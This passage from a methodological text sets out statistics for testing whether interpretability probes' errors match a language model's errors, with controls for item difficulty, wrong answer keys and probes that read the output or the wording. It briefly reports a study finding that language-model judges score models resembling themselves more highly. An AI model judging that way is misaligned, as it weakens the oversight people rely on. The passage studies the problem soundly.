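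Some questions may also have their own attractive wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this when they compared 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. A researcher with a probe could ask several unrelated models about the same 1,000 people. This would be a strict baseline, because other models may have learned the same false date from the same text, and subtracting their matches could then hide some real misrepresentations.

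Tieman and Markou divide the number of matching errors by the number of items on which at least one model is wrong, then correct for chance as kappa does. With a 40% chance of a match on each co-error, their measure would be 0.14 in the decades example. But their correction uses a single error rate for each model, so it doesn't allow for some items being harder for both models. Using the 33 co-errors expected after allowing for difficulty lowers the measure to 0.09.

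Kappa ignores which wrong answer each side gives. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a measure called CAPA, which counts two answers as agreeing only if they are the same. CAPA can also use the probabilities each side gives to all the options, so a 51% preference counts for less than a 99% one. However, its estimate of chance agreement assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options.

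CAPA is 0.26 for the single answers in the example. If only 8 of the 40 co-errors matched in content, no more than evenly spread guesses would produce, CAPA would still be 0.16, because it also rises when the probe and the network are right or wrong on the same items. Reporting the number of co-errors and the rate of content match separately gives a clearer comparison.

The two figures can also be checked against each other. Suppose that a shared false value always produces a content match, and that all other co-errors match 40% of the time. Then 28 matches imply about 20 shared false values, because 20 + 0.4 × 20 = 28. The excess after allowing for difficulty is only 7 co-errors, but it underestimates the number of shared false values because they also raise the error rates used to calculate the expected number of co-errors. If 16 of the obscure people had a shared false value, each side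 would make 64 other errors on the remaining 184. About 22 of these would coincide by chance, giving 38 co-errors in all, the number in the example. Given how uncertain both figures are, 16 and 20 are compatible.

### Confidence intervals with few errors

The content match rate is based on the 40 co-errors, not all 1,000 items. For 28 matches in 40, the 95% Wilson confidence interval, a common choice for proportions, is 55% to 82%, which is entirely above the 40% expected by chance. With 7 matches in 10 co-errors, the rate would be the same, but the interval would be 40% to 89%, and the researcher could not rule out chance.

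The choice of interval method matters most when errors are few. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some methods give narrow but inaccurate intervals. The *bootstrap*, for instance, repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the observed items, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure each time. If there are only 5 co-errors and all 5 match in content, those in every new sample will match too, so the bootstrap interval will run from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval will run from 57% to 100%.

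The bootstrap works better for kappa in a large sample. With the 1,000 items of the example, the 95% interval is about 0.20 to 0.37. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials, with both sides right about 75% of the time and no more than 90%. In their simulations, bootstrap values of kappa were too low on average when the sample was small and accuracy was very high or very low. The probe (88%) and the model (90%) in the example are barely within the recommended range.

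A researcher can set a minimum number of errors in advance. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) showed language models eight names, each paired with a task, and asked for the task paired with one of them. They measured how often a probe read the correct task on the trials that the model got wrong. Before the main experiment, they set a minimum of 30 expected wrong trials, which gives a standard error of at most 0.091. Two of the 16 models fell below the minimum, one with about 4 wrong trials in 200, and the researchers reported no figure for either. Under the same rule, the example's 40 co-errors would be enough to report a content match rate, but 20 would not.

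All these calculations treat the items as independent. If several items come from the same game or concern the same person, the researcher should resample whole games or people. Tieman and Markou faced the same problem with their 703 pairs of models because each model belonged to 37 pairs. They resampled the 38 models instead of the pairs.

### Signed errors

When the fact is a quantity, the researcher can use the size and direction of every error. Suppose she asks the model for the exact year of death. For a person who died in 1880, the probe reads 1892 and the model answers 1890. The signed errors are +12 and +10 years. For each person i, with true year tᵢ, decoded year ẑᵢ and answered year yᵢ, she calculates

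eᵢ = ẑᵢ − tᵢ and dᵢ = yᵢ − tᵢ

and then the correlation r between e and d over all the people. This is stronger evidence than a count of co-errors, because a poor probe would have to err in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. It also removes the need for a cutoff between right and wrong.

Kim and colleagues used this measure on language models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. But they subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings, so an unusual human rating would appear as an error in both and raise the correlation. A wrong date in the researcher's answer key would have the same effect.

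Signed errors can also correlate because the probe and the model both pull their answers toward the middle of the range. Suppose that each moves every date 20% of the way toward 1880, for separate reasons, and adds its own random error with a standard deviation of 5 years. Both will tend to date deaths in the 1850s too late (a positive error) and deaths in the 1900s too early (a negative error). Their errors will have a correlation of about 0.32, although the random parts are unrelated. To remove this effect, the researcher can fit a straight line predicting each set of errors from the true year, then correlate the residuals. Adding the measures of difficulty to the same regressions also removes any average shift in the errors that those measures predict.

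A correlation doesn't show whether the errors are the same size. If the model's error were always five times the probe's, r would still be 1, but the slope of a regression that predicts d from e would be 5. If the model's answers follow the year that the probe reads, the slope should be close to 1, though random error in the probe will lower it.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

Random error in the probe also lowers the correlation, an effect called *attenuation*. If the random errors of the two measures are unrelated, then

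observed r = true r × √(R_probe × R_output)

R is the *reliability* of a measure, the correlation between two repetitions of it. The researcher can estimate R_probe by correlating the signed errors of split-half probes. To estimate R_output, she can ask the model each question in two wordings and correlate the errors in its answers.

Suppose that the split-half probes' errors correlate at 0.60, the errors under the two wordings correlate at 0.80, and one probe's errors correlate at 0.42 with the errors under one wording. The corrected correlation is 0.42 ÷ √(0.60 × 0.80), or about 0.61. If the researcher had instead averaged the two probes' readings, the reliability of the average would be 0.75 by the Spearman–Brown formula, 2R ÷ (1 + R), and an observed correlation of 0.42 would correct to only 0.54. She must therefore use the reliability of the measure she actually correlated.

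The correction covers only errors that change from one repetition to the next. If both split-half probes misread the same people because both are linear, those misreadings count as reliable, and the correction is too small. The correction also magnifies any part of the correlation that comes from shared difficulty, mistakes in the answer key or a pull toward the middle, so the researcher should deal with these first. When the estimated reliabilities are too low, the corrected correlation can exceed 1. With reliabilities of 0.30 and 0.50, the observed 0.42 would become 1.08.

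Correcting the correlation for unreliability adds no evidence of a match. The correction scales up the confidence interval along with the correlation, so if the original interval includes zero, the corrected one does too. Uncertainty in the reliabilities widens the corrected interval further. The researcher should report both correlations and base the test for a match on the uncorrected one.

### Across items or across models

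All the measures so far compare items within one network. Researchers also test whether networks with better probe scores give better outputs, but this comparison across networks does not show whether the errors match item by item. Suppose that three networks make 200, 100 and 50 behavioral errors in 1,000 items, and that each network's probe makes the same number of errors as the network. The two error rates correlate perfectly across the networks, yet within each network the errors could be independent, with about 40, 10 and 2 or 3 co-errors, as expected by chance. Conversely, if several networks all had the counts of the decades example, the errors would match within each network, but there would be no correlation across networks because the error rates would not vary.

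In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 32 models to recover the grammatical structure of sentences, such as which verb a subject belongs to. They also gave each model pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, and counted how often it assigned a higher probability to the acceptable one. Their main analysis compared models, using one data point per model to predict accuracy on these pairs from the probe's score. None of the three kinds of syntax probe was a statistically significant predictor of overall accuracy. The most widely used kind explained only about 5% of the variation between models (p = 0.117).

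Comparisons across models have a problem similar to shared difficulty, because some models have better internal representations in general. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe to recover similarities in word meaning, which should have little to do with grammar, but the probe still predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. Overall accuracy can also inflate a correlation across models. Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for the judged models' accuracy, they found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 for individual judges.

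Agarwal and colleagues also made two comparisons within models. On four difficult sets of sentence pairs, they checked whether the probe found the one grammatical link that seemed most relevant to the choice, and whether the model chose correctly. In three of the sets, the two results agreed on 40–60% of pairs for most models. They also compared the probe's scores on sentences from pairs the model got right with those from pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher probe scores on the pairs they got right.

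These checks are closer to matching errors, but the 40–60% figure is not corrected for chance. If a probe finds the link in 80% of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 40% of pairs, independent results would agree 44% of the time, and the highest possible agreement would be 60%. A rate between 40% and 60% could therefore mean no relation or the closest match that the error rates allow. The second check uses the probe's score for the whole sentence, and most of a sentence's links may be irrelevant to the choice. Neither check tests whether the structure that the probe wrongly decoded would have led the model to the unacceptable sentence. The study gives good evidence that a probe's score is a poor guide to which models will do well on grammar, but it did not measure content match.

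## Why errors can match without a shared wrong state

When a probe's errors match a network's errors too often to be luck, a shared wrong state is only one possible cause. The items may be hard for both, the answer key may be wrong, or both may give the value next to the true one. The probe may be reading the network's upcoming output or the wording of the question instead of the fact. The network may also not encode the fact at all, so that both are guessing. These causes distort different measures, so each needs its own control.

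### Items that are hard for both

Items that are hard for both the probe and the network raise phi and kappa, so the researcher compares items of similar difficulty, as in the decades example.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling*, measured a link of this kind on six datasets of places and dates that Gurnee and Tegmark assembled. They asked a language model each question, such as what year George Washington died, about 20 times and calculated the variance of its answers. They sorted the items by variance and divided the list into overlapping segments. For Llama 3.1 8B, the segments held 6,000 items each and started 1,000 items apart. They trained a separate linear probe on each segment to predict the true value and scored it on held-out items.

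Probes did worse in segments where the answers varied more. Across six models, the rank correlation between the variance of the answers and the probe's R² (the share of the variation in the true values that the probe explains) ranged from −0.67 to −0.99. Wang and colleagues left out two cases in which a model answered almost everything consistently.

These correlations probably look tighter than the evidence warrants, because neighboring segments share five-sixths of their items. The list of 37,539 historical figures yields 32 segments, but only six that don't overlap. Variance is different from error, since a model that gives the same wrong year 20 times has a variance of zero. Comparing segments also can't show whether the probe and the model are wrong about the same people within a segment. Difficulty alone would produce the same pattern, because both the probe and the answers would get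 worse as the people become more obscure.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network by tracing each answer back to the coordinates of the internal activity that contributed most to it. They then set the other coordinates to zero and reran the probe. For Llama 3.1 8B and the historical figures, the top 30% of coordinates gave about the same R² as all of them. The probe needed about 40% for the historical figures with the most variable answers and about 20% for those with the least variable. They propose that variable answers draw on more coordinates, which makes the fact harder for a linear probe to learn.

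If they are right, some apparent item difficulty is a weak or scattered encoding that harms both the probe and the readout. Their errors would then share a cause inside the network, but not a wrong value. The variance of the network's own answers would also be as bad a covariate as the network's confidence. The variance of other models' answers to the same questions would be a better one.

A more direct control is to compare the probe's errors with the outputs of an unrelated network on the same items. That network's internal state can't have caused the probe's errors, so any match must come from the items, the answer key or what both networks learned from similar data. This baseline can be high, even for signed errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82,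 compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of the correlation may be due to arithmetic. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two models that answer "50%" to every question will have perfectly correlated errors.

The comparison network should be about as accurate as the one under study. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, even if they come from different companies, so a weak comparison network would set the baseline too low. On one leaderboard of 349 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer on 42% of the questions that both missed, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen at random.

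### Mistakes in the answer key

If the answer key has a wrong entry, the probe and the network can both answer correctly and still be scored as a content match between errors, as in the earlier example of a city's latitude. No measure of agreement can detect this, because the two answers do agree.

Wrong labels are more common among co-errors than in the data as a whole. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured this on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, using 50,000 images that other researchers had relabeled by hand. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the 1,892 images that every classifier in a group of 66 missed. Only 11% of the 1,892 were hard images with a correct label and a single object, where no classifier named anything that was there.

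Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of all images that every classifier misses, and c the share of wrongly labeled images that every classifier misses. The share of wrong labels among the missed images is then

θ = πc / f

In Guo's data, all 66 classifiers missed about 21% of the wrongly labeled images and less than 2% of the correctly labeled ones. A smaller f raises θ if c doesn't fall as fast. Each time Guo halved the number of missed images by requiring more classifiers to fail, the share of those images with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.34.

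A co-error is like one of these missed images, with the probe and the network in place of the classifiers. In the decades example, suppose the answer key is wrong about 10 of the 1,000 people, and the probe and the network both give the right decade for 8 of them. Those 8 people would make up 20% of the 40 co-errors and 29% of the 28 content matches, even though only 1% of the key is wrong.

Wrong labels can make a probe's errors match a network's even when neither has made a mistake. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) found such labels in their own data in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They trained a probe to predict whether two Qwen3 language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had solved hard mathematics problems correctly. Some right answers were labeled wrong, for example when a model wrote "true" and the key had "yes", or when the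 key to a true-or-false question was a letter. On such an item, the model's right answer is counted as an error. If the probe rates that answer as probably right, its prediction is counted as an error too.

On problems that the larger model seemed unable to solve from the start, the probe had given 79.7% of the answers labeled wrong at least a 50% chance of being right. Correcting the labels lowered this to 77.9%, the largest change among the figures Subhnil and colleagues report. The study's main comparison between kinds of failure barely changed. But the grader's mistakes could have had a larger effect. Problems with a yes/no or letter answer key made up 47% of the smaller model's failed attempts, and the grader had marked thousands of other attempts wrong because it couldn't parse the answer. A researcher who studied only those types of question could have found a strong match that came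 mostly from the grader's mistakes.

The basic control is to check content matches against a second source. Wrong labels are concentrated among co-errors, so co-errors are an efficient place to look for them but give misleading measurements. When there are too many co-errors to check by hand, the researcher can estimate the number of bad labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) did this for image benchmarks with two models whose errors are largely unrelated, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g. On ImageNet, where careful new labels were available, the paper measured how often the two models were wrong when they agreed. On benchmarks derived from ImageNet, their shared answer contradicted the label 1.7 to 5.8 times as often, and the paper attributed the excess to wrong labels. The researcher can't use the probe and the network for this estimate, because whether their errors are related is what the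 researcher wants to find out.

A majority vote of many models is a poor substitute for a second source when checking an answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models shared so many errors that the majority answer was often wrong. A researcher who trusted such a vote over the key would discard real errors as mistakes in the key.

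A wrong key can also hide a match. POPE tests whether models report objects that aren't in an image. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected its labels, and in one of the test's three parts the number of false reports nearly doubled for most models. The old key had listed many absent objects as present, so it counted the false reports as correct. Similarly, if a language model learned a false date from the reference work that supplied the key, the key would mark both the probe and the model as right, and the comparison would miss a real misrepresentation. The researcher should therefore also check a random sample of the items on which the key, the probe and the network all agree.

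### Values next to the truth

The decades example accounted for a shared preference for neighboring values by using each side's average preferences among the wrong values. But an average can hide large differences between items.

Suppose the probe and the model each estimate the year of a death, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 3 years, then give the decade that contains their estimate. For someone who died in 1899, each has about a 43% chance of giving the 1900s, so both do so about 19% of the time. For someone who died in 1895, the chance that both give the same wrong decade is about 0.6%. People who died at the edge of a decade would therefore account for most of the matching errors. Sorting people by fame wouldn't reveal this, because famous people are as likely as anyone else to die in a year ending in 9.

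The simplest control is to have the probe and the model both give exact years instead of decades. In this example, their signed errors then have a correlation of zero. If only categories are available, the researcher can add the distance to the nearest boundary as a covariate, or leave out people who died within a few years of a boundary.

A researcher can also count only matching errors that are far from the correct value. If the probe and the network both date a 1903 death to the 1850s, a general preference for neighboring decades can't explain the match. But this control probably excludes many real misrepresentations, because they are close to the truth, and the distant errors that remain may be too rare to measure.

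### A probe that reads the output

A probe that reads the network's coming output will match the network's errors on every measure, even if it was trained only on items that the network gets right. A researcher can check for this using the items that the network gets wrong. A probe that only reads the output should never return the true value on those items, at least when the output states the value directly.

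Ravulapalli and colleagues repeated this check on eight models that had to name the task paired with a given name. With four names, the probe returned the right task on 47% to 80% of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. The probe was therefore not simply reading the output. It may still have done so on some of the remaining trials, which are the ones that would count as co-errors.

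Comparing layers can help test whether a probe's errors match the network's because the probe is reading the network's output. The researcher trains a second probe to predict that output and notes the layer where it starts to succeed. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, probes that predicted whether a model's arithmetic was correct stayed near chance until about layer 15, then rose to between 80% and 90% in the final layers. If the first probe's errors already match the network's at layers where the second probe is still at chance, reading the output is an unlikely explanation. If the match and the second probe's success start at the same layer, the comparison can't distinguish reading the output from a shared wrong state.

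### A probe that reads the wording

A probe can also rely on the wording of the input. For instance, a person's name often suggests a country and a period. If the probe has learned to date people by their names and the network does the same, both will misdate someone with an old-fashioned name by a similar amount and in the same direction. These errors would pass both a test for content match and a test for signed errors.

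A highly accurate probe may still be detecting something other than the state it was meant to find. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that separated three supposed kinds of reasoning (deductive, inductive and abductive) with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of a language model. In a permutation test, the probability of getting this result by chance was below 0.0002. But the tasks for each kind of reasoning had their own format, which accounted for all of the separation. The permutation test could not have caught this, since it only checks whether the labels are related to the activity, not why. Accuracy was also near chance in the early layers and rose steadily with depth, so a probe that improves with depth may still be detecting format.

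The standard control is a classifier that receives only the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) used one based on word frequencies to check probes for a model's decision whether to intervene. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the probes were only slightly better than this classifier. Afterward they were much better, which suggests that the reasoning added information that wasn't in the prompt's wording.

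Even a cruder baseline can be hard to beat. Subhnil and colleagues also tried to find the step at which a failing chain of reasoning became impossible to rescue. They tested two probes, one trained on how often fresh attempts from each step succeeded and the other on whether the final answer was right. On problems held out from the first probe's training, the probes came within two steps of the right one only 30% to 36% of the time. A rule that always picked a step at a fixed fraction of the chain's length did so 48% of the time, and it beat the probes in all five training runs. Without the rule, a researcher might have taken the probes' scores as evidence that they had found the failing step in the network's activity. The result doesn't show that the activity lacks this information, because the labels were noisy and, in about half of the chains, the activity saved for the final step came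 from an earlier one.

The text-only classifier's score is not enough for a comparison of errors. The researcher should also compare its wrong answers with the network's, item by item, as she does for the probe. If the classifier's errors match the network's as well as the probe's do, the probe's match is no evidence that it has read the network's version of the fact.

She can also choose items on which the wording points to the wrong value. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such misleading queries to test probes that read from Llama 3.1 8B which capabilities a query required. The probes were right about all three aspects of the requirement in 60.5% of the queries, while three text-only classifiers were right in 36% to 39%. As a related precaution, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes training an error-detecting probe on four types of error and testing it on a fifth, so that it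 can't succeed by memorizing what each type looks like.

These controls can be too strict. If a network derives a false date from a person's name, encodes that date and bases its answer on it, the shared wrong state is real, but a classifier that sees only the name might predict the same false date. A match that fails the text-only control could therefore still come from a shared wrong state, though a match that survives it is good evidence that the probe reads more than the wording.

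### When the network encodes nothing

When the probe and the readout both guess, they will often be wrong on the same items, so phi and kappa rise, but their wrong answers need not agree. With six equally likely decades, two independent guesses that are both wrong will match one time in five. But if both always guess the most common decade, their wrong answers will always match.

One way to tell whether a probe is guessing is to train two probes on separate halves of the data and compare their answers. If the network encodes a definite false value, both probes should find it. If it encodes nothing, their answers depend on chance features of the training data and should often differ. An experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, relied on this reasoning.

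The experimenters gave the model about 4,000 invented records of sessions on a login page. The model only read the sessions and never acted in them. A user may always read, but may write only after logging in. Three failed logins lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the count to zero. A session is always in one of six states: logged in, locked, logged out with no failures, logged out with one failure, logged out with two failures, or "rule broken", which is also permanent. The records don't include the state, and the third failed login produces the same error message as the first two, so a reader can tell that the account is locked only by counting the failures.

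After each event, the experimenters saved the model's activity and used a linear probe to predict the state. No session appeared in both the training and the test data. The probe was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that saw only the text and 20% for always guessing the most common state. At positions where the same events could lead to different states depending on their order, the probe was right 80.8% of the time and a classifier that counted words was right 53% of the time. A method that ignores order can't exceed 60.4% at those positions.

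Two further controls tested how much the probe itself contributed to the score. The same procedure scored much lower on a network with random weights. The experimenters also trained probes on meaningless labels that depended only on a session's phrasing. Probes at early layers learned these labels too, so some of their success with the real states probably came from memorizing templates. The experimenters therefore did the rest of the work at layer 18, although probes were most accurate at layer 4.

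The probe recognized "zero failures" and "logged in" about 96% of the time, but "two failures" only 70% of the time. It sometimes mistook "two failures" for "locked", and sometimes the reverse. When the experimenters restricted the choice to these two states, at positions where order mattered, the probe was right 50.8% of the time, and no other layer gave a result meaningfully better than chance. In a second set of sessions, which stated the rules at the start, the probe was right 56% of the time.

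The probe shifted toward answering "locked" as irrelevant filler accumulated. Immediately after a failed login, it identified "two failures" 82% of the time. This fell to 34% after two to four turns of filler and 10% after five to eight, with "locked" as the usual wrong answer. For sessions that were actually locked, accuracy rose from 59% to as much as 96% with more filler.

To find out whether the model had miscounted or the probe was guessing, the experimenters trained two split-half probes and ran them on the items the original probe had got wrong. The new probes agreed on 34% of those items. When the errors were grouped into the 29 ways the original probe had mistaken one state for another, the highest agreement in any group was 62%. The experimenters concluded that the model kept no count and that the original probe had been guessing, even though its confidence in its wrong answers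 was 79% to 93%.

### What the agreement figure can support

The conclusion may well be right, but the best evidence for it is the 50.8%. If the model had encoded the count in a linearly readable form, some layer should have separated "two failures" from "locked". If the model had miscounted consistently, the two halves of the data should also have led to the same wrong answers.

The 34% is harder to interpret without a baseline. Two probes that picked at random between "two failures" and "locked" would agree 50% of the time, which is more than 34%. If agreement means that both new probes repeat the original's wrong answer, random picks would agree 25% of the time, slightly less than 34%. The figure also includes mistakes between other states, for which the expected rate would be different.

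Testing only items that the original probe got wrong also lowers agreement. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) reports that two classifiers trained on separate data tend to agree, over all items, about as often as each is right. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) gives a reason. It assumes that when 60% of retrained classifiers choose a state, that state is the true one 60% of the time, and that the same holds for every other percentage. The truth then behaves like the answer of one more classifier, so two classifiers agree with each other as often as either agrees with the truth. By this rule, probes that are right 88.6% of the time should agree on roughly 89% of all items.

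Suppose that retrained probes always give the right answer on 80% of items and split 60–40 between two states on the other 20%, with the truth splitting in the same way. Each probe is right about 90% of the time, and any two agree about 90% of the time. But all the errors fall among the items with split answers, where two probes agree only 52% of the time. Selecting only the errors therefore lowers the expected agreement from 90% to 52%, whether the split comes from an empty state in the network or from too little training data for the probe. The new probes also had only half the data, which probably made them less stable than the original.

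These errors could have been borderline cases even though the original probe was 79% to 93% confident in them. The probe was right only about half the time when choosing between "two failures" and "locked", so its confidence there was far too high and is a poor guide to which items were borderline.

High agreement would also have been ambiguous, because probes trained on separate halves of the data can learn the same bias. The growing preference for "locked" may be an example. A session with two failures can leave that state at the next login attempt, while a locked session can stay locked through any amount of filler. If long stretches of filler were therefore more common after a lockout, a probe could have learned to answer "locked" from the length of the stretch alone. The experimenters instead took the preference as a sign that the model became more certain of a lockout over time. Two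 probes that independently answered "locked" after long stretches 90% of the time would agree on 82% of those items without reading any count.

A fairer baseline would account for such habits by grouping the original probe's errors by type of mistake and filler length, then shuffling one new probe's answers within each group. If the two new probes agree more often before the shuffle than after it, their answers depend on something specific to the session. That could be a false count or a feature of the wording, so the text-only control is still necessary. If shuffling makes no difference, guesses with a shared default are enough to explain the agreement.

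A linear probe could also miss a count that is present. Suppose two coordinates of the activity have the same sign for "two failures" and opposite signs for "locked", with all four combinations of signs equally common. No single linear boundary separates these states well, so a linear probe would be close to chance and its half-trained versions would disagree. A small nonlinear probe could easily tell the states apart. Wang and colleagues show that language models sometimes use curved codes. For example, the activity for the 24 hours of the day forms a circle when projected onto two dimensions. Nonlinear probes can fail as well. Subhnil and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadaf in which adding certain vectors to a model's activity steered its output. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the steering worked although three decoding methods, including a two-layer probe, had all failed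 to read the answer. Failing to decode a count is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't store it than the experimenters suggest.

The login experiment's most important gap is that it had no behavioral errors to compare with the probe's. The experimenters had planned to tempt the model with a task that required writing and check whether it broke the rules when the probe predicted it would, but they never ran this test. A simple version is possible with the two confused states, because another login attempt is legal after two failures but breaks the rules after three. In sessions with exactly two failures, a researcher could ask the model whether the user may try again. If the model had miscounted, it should say no mainly in sessions where the probe's output is "locked". If it kept no count, its answers should be unrelated to the probe's output among sessions with the same amount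 of filler and similar wording.

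## When the probe and the output disagree

In the decades example, the probe and the model are both wrong about 40 people. Only the probe is right about another 60, and only the model is right about another 80. These 140 items can't contain a content match, but they help the researcher work out how many of the model's errors could come from a false value and how many of the 40 co-errors are due to the probe itself.

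### Only the output is wrong

The simplest explanation for the 60 people is that the model encodes the right decade but doesn't use it. The same could be true of a chess network that plays an illegal move even though a probe decodes the board correctly. But the probe may instead have computed the answer from other information in the activity, or learned during training to correct the model's errors. It may also have decoded the model's second-ranked answer, and sometimes it will be right by chance.

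Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often a probe is right when a language model is wrong. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* tested a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on adding pairs of three-digit numbers. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B a word for each of two keys (for instance, "apple" for KEY1 and "banana" for KEY2), with filler after each, and then asked for the value of KEY1. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested 16 models with eight names and eight tasks. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, ran a similar test on several models over the course of their training. They also had six models track the value of a variable through a Python program.

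| Study | What the model had to report | Probe's accuracy when the output was wrong | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Probing for Arithmetic Errors* | First digit of a sum | At least 80% | About 12% |
| Karim and colleagues | Word assigned to a key | 73.9% | 2% |
| Ravulapalli and colleagues | Task paired with a name | 32.1% (average of 14 models) | 12.5% |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha | Value of a Python variable | 5.8 to 9.3 times chance | One in the number of values present |

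The 80% is a lower limit. Gemma gets only about 1% of the arithmetic study's sums wrong, so the study selected 800 with about as many errors as right answers. It gives the probe's accuracy only over all 800, where it was above 90%. Even if the probe was right about every sum that Gemma got right, it must have been right about at least 80% of the others.

The four results are hard to compare directly because the studies trained their probes on different mixtures of right and wrong items, applied them to different layers and defined chance level differently.

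### Did the probe do the work?

A sum depends only on the two numbers in the prompt. If the model's activity encodes both numbers, a probe could learn to add them and give the right answer whether or not the model had computed the sum.

To test this, the arithmetic study trained small neural networks as probes at layer 5 of 26 to read the six digits of the two numbers. They read each digit correctly 88% to 100% of the time. If their errors are independent, all six readings are right for about 78% of sums, so a probe that could add should have found the right sum at least that often at layer 5. But probes for the sum became highly accurate only in much deeper layers. The paper concludes that the sum probes weren't simply doing the addition themselves.

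This is good evidence that the probes could not add the digits as layer 5 encodes them. By the deeper layers, however, the model may have computed parts of the sum, such as whether the tens carry into the hundreds, and a probe could combine these parts even if the model failed to. The paper suggests that the probes refine "partial, noisy information about the result" and doesn't claim that they read a clean copy of the answer.

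A researcher could test this further by training the same kind of probe on a quantity the model doesn't need to compute, such as the difference between the two numbers. If the probe predicted the difference as accurately as the sum, it would probably be doing the arithmetic itself.

The test with names and tasks involves no addition, but a probe could still score above zero by detecting which tasks the prompt lists. Ravulapalli and colleagues checked for this by keeping the list fixed and asking about each of the eight names in turn. A probe that only detected the listed tasks, or always chose the last one, would be right one time in eight. The actual probes exceeded that rate by 37 percentage points on average and beat it on 15 of the 16 models, so they were reading something that depended on the name in the question. But the check included trials that the models got right, so it doesn't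 establish that the probes read the pairing of name and task on the trials the models got wrong.

### Learning from the model's mistakes

Karim and colleagues give two accounts of how they trained their probe. According to the main text, they trained it on trials where the model chose the wrong word. According to the appendix, they trained it on half of all trials and scored it on the errors in the other half. The model was wrong on 80% of trials in this condition, so either way the probe learned mostly from errors.

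Such a probe can learn to undo the model's errors, as the latitude probe did. Here the errors had an obvious pattern. To make the task hard, Karim and colleagues repeated the competing word 12 times in the filler, and the model often answered with a wrong candidate. A probe could have learned to choose whichever of the two words the activity encoded more weakly. It would then be right on most errors even if the model had lost track of which word belonged to which key.

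The chance level of 2% is also too low, because it assumes a random choice among about 50 candidate words when the prompt assigns only two. A probe that detected those two and picked one at random would be right half the time. Karim and colleagues also tested the probe with twice as much filler, and it was right on 39.0% of errors. In a harder task, one key received three words in turn and the question asked for the first. The probe was right on 35.4% and 12.4% of errors there, while picking one of the three words at random would give 33%. Of the four results, only the 73.9% is clearly better than picking at random from the words the prompt assigns.

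Ravulapalli and colleagues used the stricter kind of baseline, one in eight, although their probe had to choose among 25 tasks. Their training data also included the model's errors, but the filler was random and every trial had new pairings, so the probe had less of a pattern to exploit. Their average of 32.1% is lower than 73.9%, but it's better evidence that models sometimes encode the right answer when they give a wrong one. The probe was still wrong on about two-thirds of the models' errors. Its accuracy on these errors ranged from 8% for the weakest model to 65% for OPT-1.3B, and tended to be higher for models that did better at the task.

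In the conditions with more filler, the model got no trials right, so Karim and colleagues could not have trained the probe only on correct items.

### The model's second choice

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and in these tests its answer is the token with the highest logit. When that answer is wrong, the right one may have scored a close second. A probe that reads the right answer in such a case may have found only information that is already in the logits.

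Ravulapalli and Chadha found signs of this when models tracked a Python variable. When a model gave the wrong value, they say, the value the probe recovered was the model's second-ranked token. They give figures of 0.29 to 0.41 for this but don't say exactly what the figures measure. If the figures are the share of errors in which the right value ranked second, then it ranked lower in most errors. It is clearer that the probe did not do better than the model's own scores on any of the six models.

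They also give an invented example of how a probe can be right on every error without revealing anything that the scores lack. Let the right answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose that the network's internal state encodes Z exactly. The network gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2:

| Right answer | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 (right) |
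| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) |

A probe on the internal state is right every time the network is wrong. But Z can also be read from the second score, which is −2 in one case and −1 in the other, so the scores retain the information about Z. The network errs because a fixed bias keeps the score for answer 0 highest.

In general, let R be the network's state just before it computes the scores, S the scores and Ẑ the answer with the highest score. H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once R is known, and

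H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

When a probe beats the output, this suggests a gap between the model's state and its final choice, but doesn't show whether the gap comes before or after the scores. Karim and colleagues prove that if a probe's reading carries more information about the right word than the model's chosen word does, the model has failed to use information it had. The proof is correct, but the information missing from the chosen word may still be in the scores.

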